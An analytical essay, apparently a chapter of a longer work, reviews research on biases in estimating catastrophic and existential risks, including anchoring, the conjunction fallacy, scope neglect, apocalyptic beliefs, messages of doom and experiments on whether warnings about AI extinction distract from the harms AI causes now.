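In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate how many deaths various causes produce. Participants greatly overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, according to Yudkowsky. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, though disease kills about 16 times as many, and they thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. People's errors correlated closely with the coverage, at 0.85 and 0.89, where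 1 would be a perfect match.

Part of this pattern arises because people who are unsure of a set of numbers tend to guess near the middle, so they overstate the small ones and understate the large ones whatever they have read. That can't explain why they ranked homicide above diabetes as a cause of death, but newspaper coverage may not explain it either. Combs and Slovic did not change what anyone read, so editors and readers may just share an interest in violent deaths.

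Availability can also lead people to underestimate a danger. In 1962 Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains treated the floods they remembered as the worst they needed to worry about. Many people refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices. Dams and levees make this worse by stopping the small floods that would have kept people alert. Suppose a town has a flood every five years that does $1 million of damage, an average of $200,000 a year. The town builds a levee, people put up houses behind it, and once in fifty years the river breaks through and does $20 million of damage. The average has doubled to $400,000 a year, although the town seems much safer. Ian Burton and colleagues reported in 1978 that average damage does rise after such building. This evidence is observational, however, and some people may decline insurance because they expect the government to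 help them rebuild.

Yudkowsky infers that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction, since nobody has experienced it. This is reasonable for an unfamiliar danger, such as an accident with a new technology. The inference may be weaker for catastrophes that millions of people have seen in films, because a vivid film may be as easy to recall as a real flood.

### The good-story bias

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2001 that films and novels affect which futures people find realistic, which he called the good-story bias. A film in which heroes drive off an army of robots is more fun to watch than one in which everybody suddenly dies, so studios make plenty of films about heroes and almost none about sudden extinction. Audiences may then find a robot war more realistic, even if sudden extinction is more likely.

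If Bostrom is right, the bias can run in either direction. People will overestimate the probability of disasters that have a villain, a struggle and some survivors, as in most millennial stories, and underestimate the probability of an extinction that has no plot.

Bostrom offered this as a hypothesis. Yudkowsky supports it with research on anchoring, the influence of a starting number on a later estimate. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel in front of participants that stopped at either 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent after the low number and 45 per cent after the high one. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In later studies, participants influenced by irrelevant information usually denied that it had affected them.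 In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated several anchoring tasks in 36 samples and again found strong effects.

Yudkowsky suggests that a whole book or film should have a much larger effect than a number on a wheel, but the effect could just as easily be smaller. In the experiment, people see the number just before the question, and it is on the same scale as the answer. A film about robots gives no probability, and the viewer may have seen it years ago.

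### How detail makes a story seem likelier

In their best-known problem, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and was deeply concerned about discrimination as a student. They asked 88 undergraduates to rank several statements about her by probability, and 89 per cent ranked her being a bank teller active in the feminist movement as more likely than her being a bank teller. This ranking must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

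People also make this mistake when they have money at stake. Tversky and Kahneman told 125 students that an experimenter would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones 20 times. Each student picked a sequence and would win $25 if it appeared in the rolls. The options included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65 per cent chose it. But it can't appear without the shorter sequence inside it, and at any given point in the rolls it is only two-thirds as likely.

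Professional forecasters made a similar error about world events. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group rated the probability that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations would happen that year. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although its question required two events instead of one.

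The forecasters' answers were inconsistent, but the experiment does not show which group was closer to the truth. The invasion of Poland in one group's question may have made that group too confident, or the other group may have put the chance too low because they failed to think of a likely cause of a break. The difference matters to people who estimate catastrophes, because they might need to lower the estimate for a detailed scenario or raise the one for the general outcome.

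The conjunction fallacy is real, but its size depends a good deal on the wording of the question. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer reported in 1999 that far fewer people made the mistake when asked how many women in a group of women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers. Yudkowsky overstates the case when he writes that the fallacy has survived every experiment meant to explain it away.

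Detail also affects what people will pay. In 1993 Eric Johnson and colleagues asked business students about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. On average, one group would pay $17.19 to cover the flight home, another $13.90 to cover both flights, and a third $7.44 to cover the whole trip, flights included. The students may have found it easier to picture a bomb on a plane than a danger at an unspecified point in the trip.

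In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a broader explanation called support theory. It holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so an event seems more likely when its description lists more of the forms it could take. They called this listing "unpacking". In one experiment, students put the chance that a death had natural causes at 58 per cent. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their figures added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, unpacking raised the total from 32 to 53 per cent. The correct figures were about 92 and 8 per cent, so unpacking improved the estimate for natural causes but worsened the one for unnatural causes.

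Unlike a conjunction, an unpacked list adds no conditions, so "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" is exactly as probable as "death from a natural cause". Steven Sloman and colleagues later found that unpacking can lower an estimate, rather than raise it, when the listed examples are atypical.

### A disaster in five steps

Multiplication shows how far the probability of a story can fall below its plausibility. All the figures in the following example are invented.

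| Step | Chance if the earlier steps have happened | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group sets out to make a pandemic virus | 70% | 70% |
| It recruits people with the necessary skills | 60% | 42% |
| They produce a virus that spreads easily | 50% | 21% |
| The virus reaches several continents before anyone notices | 60% | 12.6% |
| Vaccines come too late to prevent ten million deaths | 40% | 5.0% |

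The whole story has a 5 per cent chance of happening, but someone who judges it by how believable each step is may think it about as likely as not, because the average step has a 56 per cent chance. Naming the city and giving the terrorists a motive would make it a better story, but each of those details would lower the probability further.

It would be the opposite mistake to treat the terrorist story's 5 per cent as the chance of any pandemic that kills ten million people. Such a pandemic could also start naturally, escape from a laboratory or come out of a state weapons programme. Suppose these three routes have chances of 20, 5 and 2 per cent, and all four routes, including terrorism, are independent. The chance that none of them leads to such a pandemic is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 71 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 29 per cent, nearly six times the chance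 of the terrorist story.

Yudkowsky reports that people overestimate the chance that seven events with a 90 per cent probability will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events with a 10 per cent probability will happen. If the events are independent, the correct answers are about 48 and 52 per cent. He points out that extinction can happen in many ways, but that a prophecy listing alternatives sounds awkward.

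A critic can also misuse multiplication to make a danger seem negligible. If the critic splits the terrorist story into ten steps and gives each a 60 per cent chance, the combined probability is 0.6 per cent, mostly because there are ten steps. The critic may also forget that the steps are connected. A group that has recruited skilled virologists is more likely than other groups to produce a working virus, so the later steps should have higher probabilities than they would in isolation.

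Detailed arguments that humanity is safe need the same scrutiny. Yudkowsky warns against arguing that humanity is safe because of A, B, C, D and E when the failure of any one could be fatal. If the five are independent and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding, all five will hold only 59 per cent of the time. But his warning applies only where safety depends on every item. If any one of the five would be enough, safety is lost only when all five fail together, which happens once in 100,000 times. The first thing to ask about a long list of safeguards is therefore whether all of them must hold or any one would be enough.

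### Feelings about a technology

Hughes's manic and depressive errors closely resemble the affect heuristic, in which people use a general good or bad feeling to judge particular facts. Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000) gave people information about the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Information that made the risks seem greater also made the benefits seem smaller, and people who were led to see smaller benefits also saw greater risks, though the information gave no logical reason for either inference. Time pressure made this inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit much stronger.

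Participants connected high risk with low benefit. A sensible background assumption, such as that governments restrict very dangerous technologies unless they are very useful, would have led them to connect high risk with high benefit instead. Yoav Ganzach found a similar pattern among financial analysts in 2001. They expected unfamiliar stocks they thought good to have both high returns and low risk. With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns from riskier ones, as economic theory predicts.

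Yudkowsky describes the same error in himself. When he began thinking about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI and had no anxiety about it. After he studied the subject in detail, he still expected those benefits, but AI had become the technology that worried him most. Knowledge may have corrected his judgement, as it apparently did for Ganzach's analysts, although his recollection can't establish that. The experiments give a reason to be wary of any forecaster who associates a technology only with great benefits or only with catastrophe, because a technology powerful enough to produce one could often produce the other.

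### Confidence in extreme probabilities

Estimates of catastrophic risk often involve extreme probabilities, which people handle badly. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked participants for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. About 20 of 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Training substantially reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Experts can also give ranges that are too narrow. Seven internationally known engineers were asked for ranges that had a 50 per cent chance of containing the height at which an embankment would collapse, and none of their ranges contained it.

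Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues had people choose the more common of two causes of death and state the odds that they were right. When participants gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 per cent of the time. That rose to 90 per cent when they gave odds of a million to 1 or more.

These results give good reason to distrust an intuitive one-in-a-million estimate of extinction, and equally an intuitive certainty that it is coming. They don't discredit every tiny probability, since, as Yudkowsky points out, lottery companies would go bankrupt if people could not calculate very long odds correctly. But people calculate lottery odds by counting the tickets, and nobody can count the ways a new technology might fail.

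### The number of victims

A person can estimate the probability of a catastrophe correctly and still misjudge its size. In 1993 William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds drowning in oil ponds. The groups were told that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average payment by a tenth, a pattern psychologists call scope neglect.

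Kahneman and colleagues explained the result by suggesting that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil and pay according to how they feel about that. Others thought people were paying for the satisfaction of having helped, and would pay about the same for it whatever the number of birds. Defenders of such surveys objected that the questionnaire also described the birds as a share of their population. The share was about 2 per cent even for 200,000 birds, so participants might reasonably have thought all three losses were small.

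The same tendency appears with human lives. Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell found that a 600-fold increase in the stated risk from chlorinated water raised the amount people would pay only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. That increase is too small to help much in deciding which dangers to deal with first, even allowing for the other expenses that would keep people from paying 600 times as much, or more than $2,200.

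Proportions can influence people more than totals. Slovic and colleagues described safety equipment for an airport and asked participants to rate their support for it from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 when the equipment would save 150 lives, and 13.6 when it would save 98 per cent of 150 lives. "98 per cent" sounds nearly perfect, while most people have no standard for judging whether 150 lives is a lot.

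### Extinction and near-extinction

If people respond weakly to numbers, they may not see much difference between a disaster that kills most of humanity and one that kills everybody. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the difference was enormous because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, but he expected most people to disagree. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether they do.

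Schubert and colleagues asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills 100 per cent. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked the participants who gave this ranking whether the difference was bigger between no catastrophe and 80 per cent, or between 80 and 100 per cent. Those who chose the second difference considered extinction uniquely bad.

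Some participants answered different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third included a reminder of the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, a surviving humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the percentage who considered extinction uniquely bad.

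| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Answers to the plain question confirmed Parfit's expectation in all three samples. Schubert and colleagues attribute this mainly to sympathy for the people who would die, which distracts respondents from the lost future. The results for zebras and for the reminder support this explanation, because both changes raised the percentage in Britain and in the United States. The evidence from infertility is weaker, because the American increase was not statistically significant.

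None of these answers has to be a mistake. A person who cares mainly about the people now alive is right to see most of the harm in the first 80 per cent of deaths. But many participants changed their answer after a brief reminder of something they already knew, so answers to the plain question probably did not reflect a settled view.

The promise of utopia had the largest effect, which complicates Hughes's account. He argued that utopians neglect prevention because they think disaster unlikely. Schubert and colleagues found that a perfect future also makes extinction seem worse, since there is more to lose. An optimist might put a danger at 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent, but think the loss would be ten times as great. The two effects would cancel out, and the optimist should value a prevention programme as highly as someone who puts the danger at 5 per cent. In an earlier survey of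 183 Americans, those who expected a better future also tended to judge extinction as worse (correlation 0.51).

### Percentages and odds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. In an additional experiment, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When respondents answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI.

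The researchers then put the question to the same pool of people in a different form. They first showed participants ten examples of known probabilities, from a coin toss to the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of death by lightning and the 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become American president. Participants then filled in the missing number in "1 in X".

| | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples | Reduction |
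|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

With eight billion people alive, a 2 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. A government that based its budget on these surveys could justify an enormous programme or almost nothing, depending on which form it used.

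Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, gave a possible explanation in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thinks many people who give a low percentage do not really distinguish between 2 per cent and 1 in 300,000. He recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15 per cent. She may have meant only that extinction was unlikely.

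The lower answers are not necessarily better. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list of examples, several participants chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name", and if so, 1 in 30 million was no more a considered estimate than 2 per cent.

The researchers also changed two things at once, the form of the answer and the examples. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) helps to separate their effects. In three experiments on rare hazards, the answer scale, such as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000", strongly affected people's estimates. Showing people the probabilities of other risks reduced gross overestimates of rare events but did not remove the effect of the scale. Both changes could therefore have lowered the extinction estimates. A commenter on the Forecasting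 Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed a sensible test, in which some people would see the rare examples as percentages and others would see more common events as odds.

An employee of the Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, because most of the specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but if changing the form of the question moved specialists by even a thousandth as much as the public, their estimates would still change several hundredfold. As of September 2024, Karger and his colleagues had not tested the effect on specialists or superforecasters.

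Researchers can test the method of comparing risks on events with known frequencies. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he mentioned lightning, she changed this to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. One example proves little, but experiments of this kind could show which form of question produces the most accurate answers before researchers use it to estimate the risk of extinction.

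### Testing millennial belief directly

Laboratory research gives no general reason to raise or lower an estimate of catastrophe. A critic can attribute a high estimate to vivid films and a detailed story, or a low one to the lack of precedent and a failure to think of other ways a catastrophe could happen. Yudkowsky warned that every true but uncomfortable idea will seem to fit at least one known bias. He advised critics to find the factual errors in an argument before explaining it by the biases of the person who makes it, because no one can work out the yearly chance of an asteroid strike from a psychological theory.

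The experiments also leave Hughes's central claim largely untested. The questions about Linda, the birds and the causes of death have nothing to do with salvation or the end of an age. Schubert and colleagues came closest when they promised some participants a perfect future, but they asked how bad extinction would be, not how likely it was. Other researchers have tested messages of doom on the public, but these messages usually combine a frightening story with arguments that might reasonably change someone's mind.

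A direct test would give every participant the same facts about a dangerous technology and ask for the probability of a specific disaster by a specific date. One group would read only the facts. A second would also read a millennial story, in which the old world is ending, a chosen few understand what is coming and a perfect age awaits the survivors. A third would read the facts and an equally vivid story without those features, because vividness alone might change the estimates. If the millennial story changed the estimates more than the other story did, its millennial content would be the likely cause. The researchers should ask for both percentages and odds, or they might mistake a quirk of the answer scale for an effect of belief.

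## End-of-world beliefs and messages in the general public

Nearly one in three Americans in a 2025 survey expected the world to end within their lifetime. The psychologists Billet, White and colleagues ran the survey for *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026) to find out whether people with such beliefs judge real dangers differently. Hughes claimed something close to this, but Billet, White and colleagues measured existing beliefs and did not try to change them.

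People mean different things by the end of the world. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation, its transformation into a utopia, or the destruction of the Earth by a comet. So the figure of one in three doesn't measure how many people expect extinction. In an earlier study, only 3.1 per cent of participants expected human extinction within 100 years when asked about it specifically, according to Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*.

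### Five dimensions of belief

Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Billet and colleagues suspected that this question missed a lot, since some doomsday movements have started revolutions and others have waited quietly. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people in Canada and the United States and developed a 25-item questionnaire that covers five dimensions of belief.

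The main study surveyed 1,409 American adults: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. After completing the questionnaire, each participant considered one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending 10 per cent of national income, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

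The table combines results from Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026), StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) and UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*.

| Dimension | Question it covers | Response of people with higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon will the end come? | Saw more severe risks and supported more extreme action |
| Human cause | Will people bring it about? | Saw more severe risks and supported more extreme action |
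| Divine cause | Will God or another supernatural force bring it about? | Supported less extreme action |
| Personal control | How much can I influence it? | Tolerated more risk and supported more extreme action |
| Emotional tone | Will it be good or bad in the end? | Those who thought it good tolerated more risk and supported more extreme action |

Evangelicals and Muslims scored high on belief in a divine cause and were more likely than others to think the end would be good. People without a religion scored low on both and thought the end was further away. But the groups largely agreed that humans would play a part.

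These beliefs accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in perceived risk and 16 per cent of the variation in risk tolerance, according to StudyFinds. That is a respectable result for a survey of attitudes, but it doesn't help much to predict what any one person thinks. Knowing someone's beliefs reduces the typical error in guessing their perceived risk by about 8 per cent, because the square root of the unexplained share, 0.85, is about 0.92. StudyFinds compares the 15 per cent with a figure of less than 6 per cent for political conservatism, but that figure is for variation in end-of-world beliefs, not in perceived risk. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether beliefs or conservatism better predict how people see risk.

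Some of the correlation may also come from measuring the same opinion twice. Someone who thinks human beings will soon destroy the world must already think at least one danger caused by humans is severe. Another person may have read about nuclear arsenals and concluded both that the end is close and that nuclear war is a grave risk. In neither case has an apocalyptic story distorted the person's judgement of the facts. Participants also rated severity rather than the probability of a defined event by a defined date, so the survey can't show whether anyone's estimate was too high.

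Younger participants generally held stronger end-of-world beliefs, except among evangelicals and Muslims. Part of this difference could arise because younger people expect to live longer, which gives them more time to see the world end. Suppose everyone believed that the world had a 1 per cent chance of ending each year. A 20-year-old who expected to live another 60 years would put the chance of it ending in their lifetime at about 45 per cent, while a 70-year-old who expected to live another ten would put it at about 10 per cent.

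### How the dimensions compare with Hughes's four errors

Two of Hughes's four errors fit the survey fairly well. Respondents who thought the end was close resemble his apocalyptic pessimist, and they saw greater risks. Those who thought God would bring about the end resemble his fatalist, and they were less willing to support measures against the risk.

Utopian optimism, as Hughes describes it, doesn't match a high score for emotional tone well. Hughes's optimist neglects prevention because disaster seems unlikely, whereas a person with a high score may be sure that disaster is coming and think it will turn out well. People with high scores were more supportive of extreme action, which puzzled the researchers. The result remained when they controlled for religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. It may partly reflect which actions people were asked about. Someone who looks forward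 to the collapse of the present order might like the idea of overthrowing the government whether or not it reduced any risk. Comparing answers about spending with answers about martial law and revolution would help to test this.

Messianism has no clear counterpart among the questions. Those on personal control are about the participant's own influence, but a messianist may think that only a particular leader or laboratory has any.

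Hughes also argued that millennial thinkers underrate collective political action. Billet's results count against this for people who think the end is near, since these people wanted governments to do more. Billet also takes the finding as evidence against an older view that such people stop caring about the future. But Hughes's warning could still be right, because martial law and revolution closely resemble the authoritarian and violent shortcuts he expected from people who had lost patience with ordinary politics.

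An older survey comes closer to linking a millennial belief to a probability. For *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, Randle and Eckersley (2015) asked 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in early 2013 how likely it was that humans would be "wiped out" in the next 100 years. About a quarter put the chance at 50 per cent or more. The table shows how many people in each group agreed with three statements about the future.

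| Statement | Extinction below 50% | Extinction at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| The world faces a final conflict between good and evil | 29% | 58% |
| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and those we love | 44% | 60% |
| We must transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future | 78% | 77% |

Put the other way round, about 39 per cent of those who believed in a final conflict gave extinction at least an even chance, compared with about 16 per cent of everyone else. This large difference is in the direction Hughes would expect. The two groups agreed equally often with the third statement, so the difference isn't just the result of some people agreeing with whatever they read. Their equal agreement also suggests people who feared extinction had not given up on change, though more of them wanted to look after their own. We can't tell from the survey whether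 belief in a final conflict raised the estimates, or whether people who already thought the world was in great danger found the language of good and evil more fitting.

### Culture, politics and religion

Psychologists and political scientists already had a theory of why people with the same information fear different things. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in the early 1980s that people worry most about dangers that threaten the kind of society they prefer. Their cultural theory of risk classifies outlooks by how strongly a person feels bound to a group and how far rules and ranks should govern behaviour. This gives four types:

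- Hierarchists value order and authority. As *The role of cultural worldviews in predicating gambling risk perception and behavior* explains, they worry about social deviance that threatens the status quo.
- Egalitarians value equality within a close community, and tend to worry about technologies that they associate with powerful companies.
- Individualists value free choice and markets, and are more worried about restrictions on business than about its hazards.
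- Fatalists feel that other people make the rules and that they have little say in what happens.

Karl Dake turned these outlooks into survey questions so researchers could check whether the outlooks predicted people's fears. The legal scholar Dan Kahan later developed a related account called cultural cognition, in which people tend to accept evidence about a risk when it suits their group's values and look for faults in it when it doesn't. An individualist who hears that a factory is poisoning a river has a motive to question the measurements, because regulation may follow. Hughes began his account with research in this tradition.

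Cultural theory is about how people should live together, and an apocalyptic worldview adds beliefs about how long they have left and who decides. Two hierarchists may want the same laws while only one expects Christ to return within ten years. The fatalist of cultural theory also differs from Hughes's fatalist. A factory worker may feel powerless over her own life and still think governments could prevent a nuclear war, and a president may feel powerful but believe God has already fixed the date of the end.

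Billet and colleagues tested whether end-of-world beliefs still mattered after accounting for cultural worldviews, political orientation, personal experience of the risk and the norms of the participant's community. These beliefs remained among the strongest predictors, which suggests that cultural theory had omitted a relevant factor.

Religion in general is a poorer predictor of how people respond to risk. In *An (Un)Holy Trinity*, believers and non-believers in God differed in how much climate change distressed them, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for left–right political orientation. *Risk Perception of Natural and Human-Made Disasters* found that highly religious people saw less risk from disasters than secular people did in Israel, but more in Sweden.

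Even specifically apocalyptic beliefs do not always predict behaviour. In *Novel Predictors of COVID-19 Protective Behaviors Among US Adults*, people who saw the pandemic in apocalyptic terms took fewer precautions, but this link did not hold after adjustment for age, income, religiosity, political party and other characteristics. One reason the results differ from Billet's may be that Billet's participants reported what they would support, which takes no effort, whereas the COVID-19 survey asked about things people had to do.

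### Experiments on religious belief

None of the surveys shows whether beliefs about the end of the world cause people to see risks differently. To find out, researchers have to change these beliefs in some participants and not in others.

*Belief in Divine (Versus Human) Control of Earth Affects Perceived Threat of Climate Change* (2024) reports a national survey of 5,321 Americans, in which those who believed that God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth were less concerned about climate change. In a preregistered experiment with 3,333 people, manipulating belief in God's versus human control of the climate affected how severe participants thought climate change was and how much need they saw for government policy. It also reduced their demand for climate information from a government science agency. This last result matters for Hughes's argument because people who stop looking for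 evidence have fewer chances to correct a mistaken estimate.

The experiment is good evidence that believing God will prevent a catastrophe, or at least that human beings can't cause one, can influence how people see a real danger. But Christians who expect the end soon may believe something quite different.

Belief in life after death may make the end of humanity easier to accept. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports five studies that tested how people responded to an article predicting the end of humanity. Levesque (2016) describes each study in *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios*.

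In the first study, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than people who did not. The second study, with 81 participants, added an unrelated scientific article, which both groups accepted about equally, so believers were not just more trusting of anything that sounded scientific.

In the third study, some of the 80 participants first answered questions about symbolic immortality, which means living on through one's work, fame or influence on other people. Believers who had done this agreed less with the prediction that humanity would end. The fourth study, with 144 people, compared these questions with others about the participant's own death or severe dental pain. Only the questions about symbolic immortality made believers more resistant to the prediction. The fifth, with 74 people, moved the disaster 50 to 200 years into the future so that it would not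 kill the participants' families, and the results were similar.

Researchers have suggested that people resist a prediction when it threatens their hope of outlasting death. Human extinction would end any hope of being remembered, though not the hope that one's soul will survive. If this is right, a scientist who wants future generations to read her work has a motive to doubt warnings of extinction.

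Only part of this evidence is experimental. The researchers did not assign belief in the soul, so believers could have accepted the article more readily for another reason, such as familiarity with stories about the end of the world. They did control who was prompted to think about symbolic immortality, but splitting 80 people by prompt and by strength of belief leaves only about 20 in each group. The studies measured agreement with an article rather than a probability, and they can't show whether the believers' acceptance or their resistance was closer to the truth.

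These results, together with the experiment on climate change, make it hard to say that religion consistently raises or lowers estimates. A Christian might readily accept that humanity will end, because she believes her soul will survive, and also doubt that carbon dioxide will contribute to that end.

### Messages of doom

Campaigners often worry that frightening messages will lead the public to despair or disbelief. The usual evidence that they cause disbelief is *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011), which reports two experiments on global warming. In the first, 97 Berkeley undergraduates read an article that began with the same scientific facts but ended with apocalyptic consequences for half of them and possible solutions for the other half (Association for Psychological Science, *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*). Those who read the apocalyptic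 ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they had previously agreed with statements such as "by and large, people get what they deserve". Feinberg and Willer concluded that the message threatened these students' belief in a just world, and that the students protected this belief by doubting the science.

The second experiment tried to strengthen that belief in half of 45 volunteers by having them unscramble sentences about justice. All 45 then watched a video of children in danger from global warming. Afterwards, those who had unscrambled these sentences were more sceptical about global warming and less willing to change how they lived than the other volunteers.

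These results are weaker than their reputation suggests. The two endings in the first experiment differed in hope as well as fear, so the solutions in one ending may have made that group more receptive. In the second, everybody saw the frightening video, so the experiment tested the effect of the sentences, not the video. Other researchers using larger samples have often failed to reproduce effects from brief prompts like these. The same caution applies to the questions about symbolic immortality.

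A much larger test followed. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tried 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries, with a comparison group that read a passage from a literary text. That makes about 5,000 people in each group. One of the messages used a "doom and gloom" style to produce negative emotions. Its effect depended on what the researchers measured:

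- It raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 per cent, more than any other message, and it did so even among many sceptics.
- It lowered support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate.
- It reduced the number of pages people completed in a tedious number-checking task, although each page paid for the planting of a real tree.

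The first result implies that frightening messages will spread further online than calm ones even if both describe the same risk. The number of online warnings about something is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

The tree-planting result looks like fatalism, and the researchers mention learned helplessness as a possible explanation. But the messages that reduced planting also took the longest to complete, and the planting task came last, so some participants may have run out of time or patience. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time. Participants who supported climate policy more strongly planted more trees, which makes it less likely that people planted fewer because they felt they had done enough by answering the earlier questions.

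The megastudy therefore only partly supports Feinberg and Willer. Doubters did react against the frightening message, but Vlasceanu and colleagues report a reaction against policies, and people can reject a carbon tax without changing their minds about the climate. The newer study is larger, so it deserves more weight on how messages of doom affect the general public. It also gives a reason to distrust confident advice on the subject, because academics who tried to predict the American results did no better on tree planting than a simple prediction that nothing would have any effect.

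### Whether warnings about AI distract from its present harms

Some critics of warnings about AI object more to the attention the warnings take up than to their accuracy. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings draw attention away from present risks. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

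Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

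The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rose by 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested.

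Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

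This is fairly strong evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make the public care less about bias or lost jobs. It doesn't settle the argument about distraction, because people can worry about both kinds of risk more easily than a parliament can debate both or a foundation can fund work on both. Critics concerned about legislation and research grants would need evidence on how politicians and funders spend their time and money.

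The rise in perceived capability is the more relevant result for Hughes's question. It shows that reading about doom can change how people judge a technology, at least for a few minutes, but not that the change was a mistake. Readers may learn from a headline that experts are worried, and the experiments did not separate that information from the story around it. The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because participants judged how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. A person could sensibly think AI capable of causing a disaster that will probably never happen.

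### What polls about AI measure

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73 per cent of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

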